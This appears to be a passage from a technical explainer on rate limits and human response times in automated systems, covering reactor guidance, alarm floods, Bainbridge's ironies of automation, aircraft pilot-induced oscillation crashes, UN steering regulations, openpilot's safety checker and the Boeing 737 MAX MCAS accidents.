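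A reactor should need no human help for about 30 minutes after a signal that the plant needs protection, according to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. During that time operators may start a safety system, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly. The guide also cites international guidance that gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

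ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes is not based on measurements of how long operators take. The rule exists to make designers provide enough automatic protection, on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong. The NRC made a similar assumption in an early cost estimate, using rough guesses that operators would fail about once in 100 attempts during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. Still, the crew at Rancho Seco needed 26 minutes to restore power, so half an hour is not excessive.

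ONR allows exceptions to the 30 minutes when the operator has little to work out. Most of that time is for understanding the fault and choosing a response. A crane driver needs very little time for either, because the driver is already controlling the load, can see what has gone wrong, and always has the same remedy, which is to stop.

### Several alarms at once

All these times apply to an operator who has only one fault to deal with. EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from an equipment users' association, and ISA-18.2, an American standard for them, both set about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable average for one operator in normal running. Under ISA-18.2, the most one operator can manage is about two alarms in ten minutes, and more than ten in ten minutes is classed as a flood.

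Response times grow when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. Suppose ten alarms arrive one minute apart and each takes the operator two minutes to handle. The operator finishes with the first alarm two minutes after it sounds. The tenth waits nine minutes before the operator starts on it, so its response time is 11 minutes, although the operator works at the same speed throughout. Testing each alarm separately would miss this delay, because every response would take two minutes.

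Putting the most urgent alarm first helps only if the system can identify it. How quickly people respond to a fault therefore depends on what else is going wrong, and a single failure can easily set off many alarms.

### Why watching is slower than operating

People also miss signals when too little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened about a dozen times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that.

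Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew a strong conclusion from this kind of research. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens, and that watching for rare faults is therefore "humanly impossible". Mackworth's own numbers are a little kinder, since his participants still caught most of the signals at the end of two hours. But his signals came every few minutes, while someone watching a reliable machine may wait months for a fault. (A later section looks at fatigue among people who approve AI agents' actions.)

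Bainbridge's remedy was an automatic audible alarm, but someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Having the operator write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's larger argument is that an operator who notices a fault may no longer have the skill to correct it. Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to step in when the automation fails. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent years only watching may have become inexperienced again, and will have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need an operator to step in,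 may require the greatest spending on training.

A person who has only been watching an automated process lacks a clear picture of what it has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what the process is doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time, and must either act on very little information or catch up while the fault continues. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until the controller can no longer compensate.

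Bainbridge notes that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. For a person to monitor the details, the computer must use methods and work at a rate that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. A speed limit can provide a suitable rate, but it doesn't make the methods understandable or keep the person alert. It may even make the display duller to watch. According to *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields, technology had become faster and more reliable since Bainbridge's paper, but the ironies remained.

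### From an average to a limit

Suppose the warehouse's 40-minute response time is an average, and response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The limit of 0.2°F a minute then fails half the time, because half of the responses take longer than 40 minutes.

About 95% of the responses take effect within 60 minutes. Dividing the 8°F margin by 60 gives a limit of 0.13°F a minute, a third lower than before. With this limit, only one full-speed fault in 20 exceeds the margin before the response takes effect. If such a fault happens once a year, the warehouse would lose its goods about once every 20 years on average, instead of once every two years.

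Real response times are seldom symmetrically distributed. The control-room times reported by Beare and colleagues were mostly clustered at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones, and a log-normal distribution fits this shape fairly well. Suppose the warehouse's response times have the same shape, with a median of 30 minutes and a mean of 40. The table compares the two cases.

| Designed for | Symmetric: response time | Symmetric: limit per minute | Skewed: response time | Skewed: limit per minute |
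|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 minutes | 0.20°F | 40 minutes | 0.20°F |
| 95th percentile | 60 minutes | 0.13°F | 105 minutes | 0.08°F |
| 99th percentile | 68 minutes | 0.12°F | 175 minutes | 0.05°F |

With the skewed response times, a limit based on the average fails for about 35% of faults, compared with 50% for the symmetric times, but the slow responses take much longer. At 0.2°F a minute, the setpoint drifts 21°F during a 95th-percentile response, compared with 12°F in the symmetric case. Two warehouses with the same average response time can therefore need very different limits.

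For the tank in the previous section, the permitted rate is inversely proportional to the square of the response time. If the tank's 10-minute response time is also an average, and individual times vary around it in the same proportions, designing for the 95th percentile lowers the limit from 20 litres a minute every minute to about 9 in the symmetric case and 3 in the skewed case.

The higher percentiles are also the hardest to measure. Among 24 teams, only about one should be slower than the 95th percentile, so a 99th percentile from the same data would depend almost entirely on which curve the engineer chose to fit. A percentile calculated only from people who responded leaves out those who never did, so the warehouse still needs a ceiling on the setpoint in case someone never responds.

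## How a rate limiter works and how it can destabilise a feedback loop

A rate limiter takes only a few lines of code. At each time step, it subtracts its last output from the new command to find the gap, and multiplies the permitted rate by the length of the step to find the largest change it may make. If the gap is no larger than that change, the limiter outputs the new command. Otherwise, it moves its output towards the command by the largest permitted change.

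Suppose a rate limiter restricts an aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, to 20 degrees a second. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the elevator can move at most 2 degrees per step. It starts at 0 degrees. The pilot's command jumps to 10 degrees and then falls.

| Step | Command (degrees) | Gap from last output | New output (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
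| 1 | 10 | +10 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | +6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | −6 | 0 |

The command starts to fall at step 2, but the output is still below it and keeps rising until the two are equal. By step 5, the pilot wants 4 degrees in the opposite direction, but the elevator has only just returned to zero.

### The settings on an industrial limiter

Rockwell Automation's *Rate Limiter (RLIM)* describes a limiter for factory controllers that has separate maximum rates for rising and falling output. If the elevator's falling limit were 40 degrees a second, the last two outputs in the table would be 0 and −4, the same as the commands.

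The limiter also needs the correct time between updates, because it caps the change per step. If a program assumes steps of 0.1 seconds but runs every 0.05 seconds, the output can move at twice the intended rate. Rockwell's instruction uses the elapsed time, and in one timing mode it sets a warning flag if the interval is off by more than a millisecond. NI tells users to give its limiter the same interval as the controller that feeds it.

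Restarting Rockwell's limiter can cause the kind of jump it is meant to prevent, because on its first run it sets its output equal to the command. NI's block lets the engineer specify the first output, and the actuator's current position would be a sensible choice. Rockwell's limiter also has a bypass input that passes the command straight through, so any program that can set this input can remove the limit.

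Neither block limits acceleration. The output can go from standing still to full speed in a single step, which may jolt a heavy machine. An acceleration limit applies the same subtraction to the speed. With a limit of 100 degrees per second per second, the elevator's speed could change by 10 degrees a second at each step, so it would move 1 degree in the first step and 2 degrees in each step after that. A jerk limit does the same to the acceleration, so that the force on the machine builds up gradually. (A later section covers controllers that learn to give smooth commands in the first place.)

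These smoother limits make reversals even slower. An elevator moving at 20 degrees a second would take 0.2 seconds to stop and would travel another 2 degrees in the wrong direction. The limiter therefore has to start braking before the output reaches the command, or the output will overshoot.

### How much delay a limiter adds

The delay is easiest to calculate for a command that swings back and forth as a sine wave. Let A be the distance it swings either side of the centre, and ω its angular frequency in radians per second. The command moves fastest as it passes the centre, at a rate of Aω. A limiter with a maximum rate of R has no effect until Aω exceeds R. Once Aω is more than about 1.9 times R, the output never catches up for long enough to follow the command, so it always moves at full speed, first one way and then the other, and its graph is a triangle wave.

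Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive two formulas for the triangle wave:

gain = 4R ÷ (πAω)

phase lag = arccos(πR ÷ (2Aω))

The gain is the size of the output relative to the command. The phase lag is how far the output trails the command, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle.

For example, a command might swing 10 degrees either side of centre at 5 radians a second, with a rate limit of 20 degrees a second. The command's top speed is 50 degrees a second, well over the limit. Each cycle lasts 1.26 seconds, so the output moves in each direction for 0.63 seconds and covers 12.6 degrees, or 6.3 degrees either side of centre. As in the table above, the output turns back only when the falling command meets it. The command's fall from 10 degrees to 6.3 takes 0.18 seconds, or 51 degrees of the 360-degree cycle.

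The gain is about 0.51. This is less than 6.3 divided by 10 because the formula uses only the triangle wave's sine component at the command frequency, whose amplitude is about 81% of the triangle wave's.

The next table keeps the same limit and frequency and changes only the size of the swing.

| Command swing either side of centre (degrees) | Gain | Phase lag (degrees) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
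| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 38 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 51 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 72 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 81 | 0.28 |

The limiter has no effect on a 4-degree command, but it delays the output by more than a tenth of a cycle when the command is 8 degrees. The delay would not appear in a test that used only small commands.

A real actuator lags behind its command even when it is moving well below its maximum speed. Klyde and Mitchell simulated one that normally lagged by 0.05 seconds. When a large command kept it at its maximum speed, the lag rose to 0.15 seconds.

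### Why a late correction makes things worse

Feedback works because a correction opposes the error. If an aircraft's nose is too high, the elevator pushes it down. But if the nose is swinging up and down and the correction arrives half a cycle late, the elevator pushes the nose down when it is already too low. Every loop has some lag from its sensors, computers and moving parts. The phase margin is the additional lag a loop can take before its corrections make the oscillation grow.

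The control system of an unstable fighter such as the Swedish Gripen typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees, according to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, which makes the Gripen. The 51-degree lag in the example exceeds that margin. The comparison is only rough, because the limiter also halves the gain, and weaker corrections can make a stable system steadier. An unstable aircraft benefits less, because it needs corrections of a certain strength to keep flying.

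A pilot steering by eye is also part of the loop, and tends to respond to lag in ways that make it worse. The pilot pushes the stick forward, sees no response and pushes further. When the nose drops, it drops too far, so the pilot pulls back harder than before. Each larger movement increases Aω, which increases the lag. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The usual first remedy is to let go of the stick, but *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, a chapter from an American study of these events published by National Academies Press, points out that pilots can't always do this safely.

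The same chapter describes how suddenly the problem can appear. A team was testing a backup control system for the F-14 fighter that cut the maximum speed of its tail surfaces from 35 degrees a second to 10. The team knew this might cause oscillations, so the pilot approached a tanker aircraft in stages, checking the handling at each distance. The handling was excellent to within about 5 feet of the refuelling basket. As soon as the probe made contact, the F-14 began to oscillate, and it was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees before the probe came free.

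Instruments on a later flight with a similar outcome recorded that the pilot's stick movements tripled in the seconds before contact. He had been flying in formation with the tanker's fuselage to within feet, then switched to aiming at the basket to within inches. According to the formulas above, tripling a command that was just about to reach the limit, while keeping its frequency the same, adds 58 degrees of lag.

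Calculations that leave out the limiter miss this too. The X-15 rocket plane began to oscillate as it landed from its first flight in 1959. Its tail surface could move no faster than 15 degrees a second. Klyde and Mitchell applied several standard tests for this kind of oscillation without including the limit, and the aircraft passed them all. They then added the limit to one of the tests, at the frequency of the actual oscillation. It had no effect on commands of 3 degrees and little on commands of 6, but at 9 degrees the aircraft was clearly prone to oscillate.

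However, a rate limit does not always cause trouble in flight. In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew an aircraft that could imitate the handling of other aircraft, with rate limits from 10 to 157 degrees a second. Klyde and Mitchell describe one configuration that responded quickly and was stable without computer help. With a limit of 20 degrees a second, the pilot rated it 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Without an effective limit, it had scored 4. The pilot could control it with small, short movements that seldom reached the limit, and the limit softened its abrupt response.

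### The Gripen crashes of 1989 and 1993

The first Gripen prototype crashed in February 1989 while landing from its sixth flight. Aeroseum's *The Gripen* describes the aircraft swinging violently from side to side while the pilot tried to abandon the landing. It touched down, veered and overturned, leaving the pilot with minor injuries, according to FFV Aerotech's *Haveri med JAS 39 Gripen* (1989), a staff notice from the same day. FV-Nytt's *Positivt innehåll* (1994) reported that a parliamentary commission had concluded that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control system's problems in the years before the crash.

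In August 1993, the same pilot was displaying a production Gripen over central Stockholm. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigators, Statens haverikommission, he was coming out of a slow, steep turn at a height of 270 metres when he moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings. The aircraft rolled faster than it had in rehearsal, so he moved the stick left to stop the roll and forward to lower the nose. These movements drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft's response began to fall further and further behind the stick.

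The Gripen needs constant corrections from a computer to stay stable, and the computer uses the same control surfaces as the pilot. When the pilot pulled back hard to level off, the delay caused the computer to push the nose up at the same moment. The nose then rose faster than the surfaces could move to stop it, even with the stick fully forward. The aircraft was uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after it started to leave the turn, and the pilot ejected less than four seconds later. He was unhurt, but about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, and one woman spent three weeks in hospital with burns.

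An analysis cited by National Academies Press found that the delay between the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's pitch response had grown from under 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. A single limiter can delay an oscillation by up to a quarter of a cycle, which is far less than 0.8 seconds for an oscillation as fast as the one in the example. In this case, however, the pilot's commands had reached the limits on both the angle and the speed of the control surfaces, and those limits had also disabled the computer's stabilising corrections.

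The aircraft had a warning that came on when its control surfaces had been moving at full speed for too long. Engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing the effect on each one. The full-speed warning came on after the pilot had lost control. Statens haverikommission also doubted that a pilot would notice it on an ordinary warning panel at such a moment. In tests a few months earlier, the warning had come on during hard manoeuvres when the handling seemed normal, and the evaluation had recommended making it less prominent or removing it.

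Saab had good evidence that the limit was dangerous. In its simulations of landing in turbulence, pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed more than about 2% of the time. Engineers also knew that the aircraft could pitch up into a stall, but judged that no pilot would make the stick movements needed to cause this. The investigators thought this judgement was reasonable, but wrote that the known effects of the limit should have prompted deeper analysis.

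One problem was that Saab validated the handling in ground simulators, where pilots flew more gently. When landings were compared, three test pilots had stick-activity scores of 14, 24 and 11 in the air, but only 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. Since the limiter adds no lag to gentle commands, the simulator could easily have made the aircraft look safer than it was.

### The YF-22 crash of 1992

The YF-22, a prototype American fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in April 1992 during its second low pass over the runway. The pilot raised the landing gear at about 40 feet, and the nose began to swing up and down. The aircraft hit the runway after four or five swings. The pilot survived, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

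The chapter from National Academies Press traces the start of the oscillation to a change in the control program. Raising the landing gear had switched the program to settings in which a small stick movement produced a much larger command to the tail. Those settings were meant for high-altitude flight with thrust vectoring, which steers the engines' exhaust. Test procedures required thrust vectoring to be off at low altitude, but the team had left it on.

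The flight recording shows the tail surfaces moving in a triangle wave at their limit of 60 degrees a second. They never reached the end of their travel, so the limit on their angle had no effect. The oscillation repeated about every 1.5 seconds, which at 60 degrees a second allows a swing of about 22 degrees either side of centre. The recorded swing was about 20 degrees.

The limit did not start this oscillation. *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (National Academies Press, 1997) notes that control surfaces almost always reach their maximum speed in severe pilot-induced oscillations, but this alone doesn't show that the limit caused them, because a large, fast oscillation from any cause will drive the surfaces to that speed. Klyde and Mitchell conclude that rate limiting can either trigger an oscillation or result from one. In both cases, the added lag makes recovery harder.

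The production version of the aircraft had a similar problem in 2004, when it flew through another jet's wake. According to FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe*, the tail surfaces moved up and down at their maximum speed but could not stop the growing oscillation, although the pilot's inputs were appropriate for the motion he felt. The aircraft landed safely. U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005) gives a deficiency in the flight control system as the primary cause. (A later section covers MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system that repeatedly pushed the nose down by itself.)

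### Integrator windup

A controller can overcorrect without a pilot. Many controllers contain an integrator, which adds up the error over time and keeps changing the command until the error is gone. This works well for small, persistent errors, but if a limiter slows the actuator, the error lasts longer and the integrator keeps adding it up. Engineers call this integrator windup.

Suppose a heating controller raises its valve command by 2 percentage points a minute for every degree the water is too cold. The water is 10 degrees too cold, so the command rises by 20 points a minute, but a limiter lets the valve open by only 5 points a minute. The heat takes a while to reach the sensor, so the command keeps rising at the same rate. After four minutes, the command is at 80% and the valve is at 20%.

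When the heat arrives, the water is soon 5 degrees too hot, and the command starts to fall by 10 points a minute. The valve is still far below the command, so the limiter keeps opening it even though the water is already too hot. If the water stays 5 degrees too hot, the valve keeps opening for four minutes, until it meets the falling command at 40%.

The simplest remedy is to stop the integrator from adding error in the direction that the limiter is holding back. The command then stays close to the valve, at about 20%, and the valve starts to close as soon as the water is too hot. The integrator must still be able to add error in the other direction, or it could get stuck. In back-calculation, the controller uses the gap between its command and the actual output to reduce the integrator's total. Another kind of controller has no stored total to wind up. At each step it calculates a change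 and adds it to the valve's actual position.

A limit on the valve's range also causes windup, because the integrator's output can keep rising after the valve is fully open. All these remedies work for either kind of limit, as long as the controller receives the actual output. If a designer places a limiter directly after the controller, as NI instructs, and doesn't feed the limiter's output back to the controller, the controller will calculate its next command as if the valve had fully carried out the last one.

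An integrator between the pilot's control column and the elevator was a major cause of a pilot-induced oscillation in a Boeing 777 during a test landing in 1994. The elevator reached its maximum speed during the oscillation. According to National Academies Press, Boeing changed how the integrator worked to remove a delay when the pilot reversed a large command. That delay resembles windup, but later tests showed that the integrator's gain was also too high for the landing, so Boeing cut it from 8 to 3 at touchdown.

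### Designing the rest of the loop around the limiter

The remedies for lag and windup both make the rest of the loop account for the limiter. Saab did this with the Gripen after the second crash. FlightGlobal reported that new software restricted the pilot's commands as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, and removed the delay when the pilot quickly reversed direction.

A Saab patent, *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, describes one way to remove that delay. The circuit measures how far the limited output has fallen behind the command, filters this shortfall and subtracts it from the incoming command. In a simplified version of the elevator example, the command at step 1 is 10 degrees but the output reaches only 2, a shortfall of 8. At step 2 the command drops to 8, and subtracting the shortfall leaves 0. The elevator therefore moves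 back down in the same step as the pilot's command, whereas the ordinary limiter would have raised it to 4.

The drawback is that the elevator is now 8 degrees away from the position the pilot commanded, and it can't return until the correction fades. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) reports that such limiters can recover much of the lost phase with only a small, temporary offset after a rapid reversal.

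Pilots also need to know when the limiter is acting. In some older aircraft, the stick became stiffer when the control surface could not keep up, because a hydraulic valve had reached its stop. The Gripen's stick had only springs, so it felt the same however far the surfaces lagged behind, and the pilot could move it as fast as his arm allowed.

A designer can avoid much of the problem by limiting the setpoint instead of the actuator. In the heating system with a limit of 2 degrees a minute on its target temperature, the controller can still move the valve at full speed to correct an error, so the limit adds no lag to the correction. The limit does add lag if a person or a second program keeps adjusting the setpoint according to the room's temperature. Someone who turns the thermostat up again because the room is still cold is making a slower version of the same mistake as the pilot who pushes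 the stick further.

If the limiter is a separate checker, it can report its actual output to the controller without accepting any instructions from it. The controller can then account for the limit but can't change it.

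## Limits in cars and aircraft that leave time for a human to take over

Many cars can steer and control their own speed while a driver supervises, which engineers call Level 2 automation. If the steering goes wrong, the driver has to notice and turn the wheel back before the car leaves its lane. Designers can limit how hard the system steers to give the driver time to do this, but they allow little time.

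### The UN limits on automatic steering

Regulation 79 (UNECE, 2019), issued by the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules many countries share, sets limits for lane-keeping systems. In a passenger car, the system may produce a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s², about a third of gravity. Lateral jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. The driver must also be able to overpower the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up a 5-kilogram bag. The stated aims are to keep the driver able to steer and to avoid unexpected behaviour by the car.

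UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is a newer regulation for systems that assist with steering and speed together. Its original text has the same limits of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ for cars. It also requires every control action to remain controllable for the driver, including those caused by a failure or by the system switching off. Manufacturers must allow for the driver's reaction time in each situation, but the controllability rules don't specify a time in seconds. Manufacturers may limit the steering output, monitor the driver or use other methods, and must explain their choice to the approval authority.

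UNECE has amended both regulations since those editions. Changes to Regulation 79 that bring it into line with Regulation 171 took effect on 26 September 2025, according to Global Auto Regs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The official Spanish text of Regulation 171, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), includes amendments that took effect the same day. Global Auto Regs also lists a further series of amendments to Regulation 79, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in March 2026, partly to allow approval of automated vehicles without manual controls.

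### How far a car drifts before the driver reacts

Suppose a car is travelling straight along its lane when a fault starts to steer it sideways at a constant lateral jerk j. After t seconds, its lateral acceleration is jt, its sideways speed is jt²/2, and it has moved sideways by

jt³ ÷ 6

At a constant jerk of 5 m/s³, the drift is 0.83 metres after one second and 22.5 metres after three. The 3 m/s² cap on acceleration takes effect after 0.6 seconds, so it barely reduces the drift in the first second but roughly halves it over three.

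Because the limits apply to jerk averaged over half a second, they still allow sudden changes in acceleration. A system could raise its lateral acceleration by 2.5 m/s² instantly and then hold it steady for half a second, and the average jerk would still be 5 m/s³. The hourly average for cooling a reactor also allowed sudden changes. The last column of the table shows the drift if a fault causes the largest sudden change that the average allows.

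| Time since the fault began | Steady jerk, no acceleration cap | Steady jerk, 3 m/s² cap | Sudden jump, 3 m/s² cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8 metres | 0.8 metres | 1.3 metres |
| 2 seconds | 6.7 metres | 4.4 metres | 5.6 metres |
| 3 seconds | 22.5 metres | 11.0 metres | 12.8 metres |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the jerk is steady and the cap applies, the car reaches the line in about one second. By then it is moving sideways at 2.1 metres a second, and an equally strong correction would need another 0.7 metres to stop the drift. To stay in the lane, the driver would have to start correcting within about 0.8 seconds.

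This may be possible for an alert driver who is already holding the wheel, but the time is much too short for a driver who needs the average 2.72 seconds found in the driving studies. By then the car would be almost 9 metres off course. Regulation 79 also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for a while. The car must show a warning within 15 seconds and sound one within 30, and the system must switch itself off within 30 seconds of the sound starting. A driver could therefore go nearly a minute without holding the wheel.

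A designer could work backwards from a longer response time. To keep the drift within M metres for T seconds, the jerk must satisfy

j ≤ 6M ÷ T³

With 0.85 metres and one second, the limit is 5.1 m/s³, almost exactly the UN figure, though UNECE may not have calculated it this way. With three seconds, it falls to 0.19 m/s³. A car with that limit would need about 16 seconds to reach the lateral acceleration for a 3 m/s² bend. At 30 metres a second, it would travel nearly half a kilometre in that time, so it couldn't follow an ordinary motorway junction. The steering limit therefore can't make up for an inattentive driver, and the regulations need driver monitoring as well.

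Driver monitoring may not solve the attention problem that Bainbridge described. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a Substack essay, argues that expecting supervisors to react instantly to a rare mistake is "asking those people to be superhuman".

Even the 3 m/s² cap has drawbacks. AVERE, an electric-vehicle association, proposed letting cars exceed it by up to 40% for up to two seconds when a bend tightened unexpectedly. The aim, according to Global Auto Regs' *UN R79*, was to avoid behaviour that could confuse the driver or the vehicles behind. The UN working party remained divided in 2020, and the Netherlands opposed a revised proposal in 2021, according to Global Auto Regs. An extra 1.2 m/s² for two seconds moves a car a further 2.4 metres. That could keep the car in its lane in a tightening bend, but could push it out of its lane if the system had misjudged the bend.

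### How openpilot enforces its limits

The company comma.ai makes openpilot, open-source software that steers a car and controls its speed under a driver's supervision. The software's documentation page *Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path so quickly that the driver cannot react safely.

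To meet the second requirement, which is to leave the driver time to react, comma.ai follows two international standards for driver assistance. It calculates that under their lateral limits, maximum steering moves the car one metre off course in 0.9 seconds. The UN limits give nearly the same result, 0.88 seconds, if the lateral acceleration jumps as in the last column of the table, and 1.1 seconds if the jerk is constant. The driver therefore has about one second before the car is one metre off course.

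The limits run on the panda, a separate device that connects openpilot's computer to the car's internal network. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda passes on control messages only after the driver has turned on cruise control, and it must stop sending them as soon as the driver touches the brake. It also restricts what the messages can command. Because the panda is a separate checker of the kind described in the first section, users can replace the neural network that determines where to steer without weakening the limits.

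In openpilot's public code for Toyota cars, the panda checks each command for steering torque (the turning force on the steering) and blocks any that breaks its limits. One version allows a maximum torque of 1,500 in the car's own units, and each command may raise the torque by at most 15 or lower it by at most 25. At 100 commands a second, the torque takes at least a second to reach its maximum but can return to zero in 0.6 seconds. The panda also uses its own clock to check that the torque changes by no more than 450 in a quarter of a second, so a faulty computer can't get round the limit by sending commands more often.

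Some cars accept a steering angle instead of a torque, and the safe limit on that angle depends on the car's speed. Ignoring tyre slip, a typical car travelling at 10 metres a second must turn its front wheels about 4.6 degrees to produce a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², but at 30 metres a second it needs only about half a degree. A fixed limit that suited town driving would therefore let the car swerve far too sharply on a motorway.

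Anyone can edit openpilot's code, including the checks. Versions that change the safety code must pass the full set of safety tests, and comma.ai bans users from its servers if their version breaks its rules. This discourages people from removing the limits but can't prevent it.

The panda also can't phase out steering assistance gradually, because it can only block commands. If the steering stops in a bend that requires 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and the wheels straighten at once, the car drifts 0.85 metres towards the outside of the bend in about 0.75 seconds, which is faster than in the steering fault on a straight road. comma.ai tells developers that doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system, because the driver is supposed to be ready to steer. However, Regulation 171 requires the system to end its assistance in a controllable way, and after a failure to reduce it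 gradually if that is safe. Something other than the panda therefore has to keep steering while the driver takes over.

### Autopilot fault tests and the three-second assumption

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for certifying airliner autopilots specifies how long a pilot is assumed to take to respond to a fault. In tests, engineers inject a fault, such as a sudden full command to the elevator, while the test pilot's hands are off the controls. The pilot waits until an ordinary airline pilot flying in cloud would recognise that something was wrong. In climb, cruise or descent, the pilot then waits another three seconds before correcting. During manoeuvres or an approach to land, the extra wait is only one second because pilots are expected to be paying closer attention.

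The aircraft must remain safe while the pilot takes over. One criterion is that the load on it stays between zero and twice normal gravity, or 0 to 2 g. Suppose a fault raises the load steadily from 1 g. The pilot recognises the fault after half a second and takes three more seconds to act, and the aircraft needs another half second to respond. The load must not rise by more than 1 g in those four seconds, so the maximum rate is 0.25 g a second. If pilots took ten seconds to act instead of three, the total would be 11 seconds and the limit would be 0.09 g a second.

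The test shows what the aircraft does if the pilot waits three seconds. It can't show how long pilots actually wait, because the test pilot knows that a fault is coming and the instructions fix the delay. The recognition point is also a judgement, and can be especially hard to place for a slow fault or one that sets off misleading alarms.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on a similar assumption for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated on the 737 MAX while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface to which the elevator is attached.

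MCAS moved the stabiliser at up to 0.27 degrees a second for up to 9.3 seconds, so one activation could move it by at most 2.5 degrees. The limit was 0.6 degrees in an earlier design, but Boeing raised it when extending the system to lower speeds. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could activate again and move the stabiliser by another 2.5 degrees.

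In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the automatic stabiliser control on the Boeing 737 MAX. In that time, MCAS could move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, and described the result as catastrophic.

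MCAS took its angle of attack from only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the control column for most of the flight, and other alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew were also looking for a checklist and talking to air traffic control. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The stabiliser moved further and further nose-down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

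A different crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the night before. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and after three activations they disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches. However, they had not followed the quick sequence that Boeing assumed either.

On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the first officer called for the cut-out switches about 35 seconds after the first activation. Ethiopia's preliminary accident report gives the stabiliser's position in trim units of about one degree each. A lower number means the stabiliser pushes the nose down more.

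| Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before the first activation | 4.6 |
| First MCAS activation | 2.1 |
| Crew trims nose-up | 2.4 |
| Second MCAS activation | 0.4 |
| Crew trims nose-up | 2.3 |
| Crew uses the cut-out switches, and a third MCAS command has no effect | 2.3 |
| About two and a half minutes later | 2.1 |
| Electric trim works again, and the crew makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
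| Last MCAS activation | 1.0 |

None of the activations exceeded 2.5 degrees, but together they moved the stabiliser 5.8 degrees nose-down. The crew's corrections recovered only 2.4 degrees. With the motor disconnected, the pilots had tried to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel but could not. The aircraft was flying at a speed that put heavy air loads on the tail. After the last activation, it dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

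The crew's trim switches were also slower than MCAS. They moved the stabiliser at about 0.2 degrees a second with the flaps retracted, so undoing a full activation of 2.5 degrees took more than 12 seconds. A pilot who trimmed for only five seconds after each activation would recover just 1 degree. Starting at 4.6 units, the stabiliser would reach zero during the third activation, about 45 seconds after the first began. The limit on each activation limited the total movement only if the crew fully undid each activation before the next.

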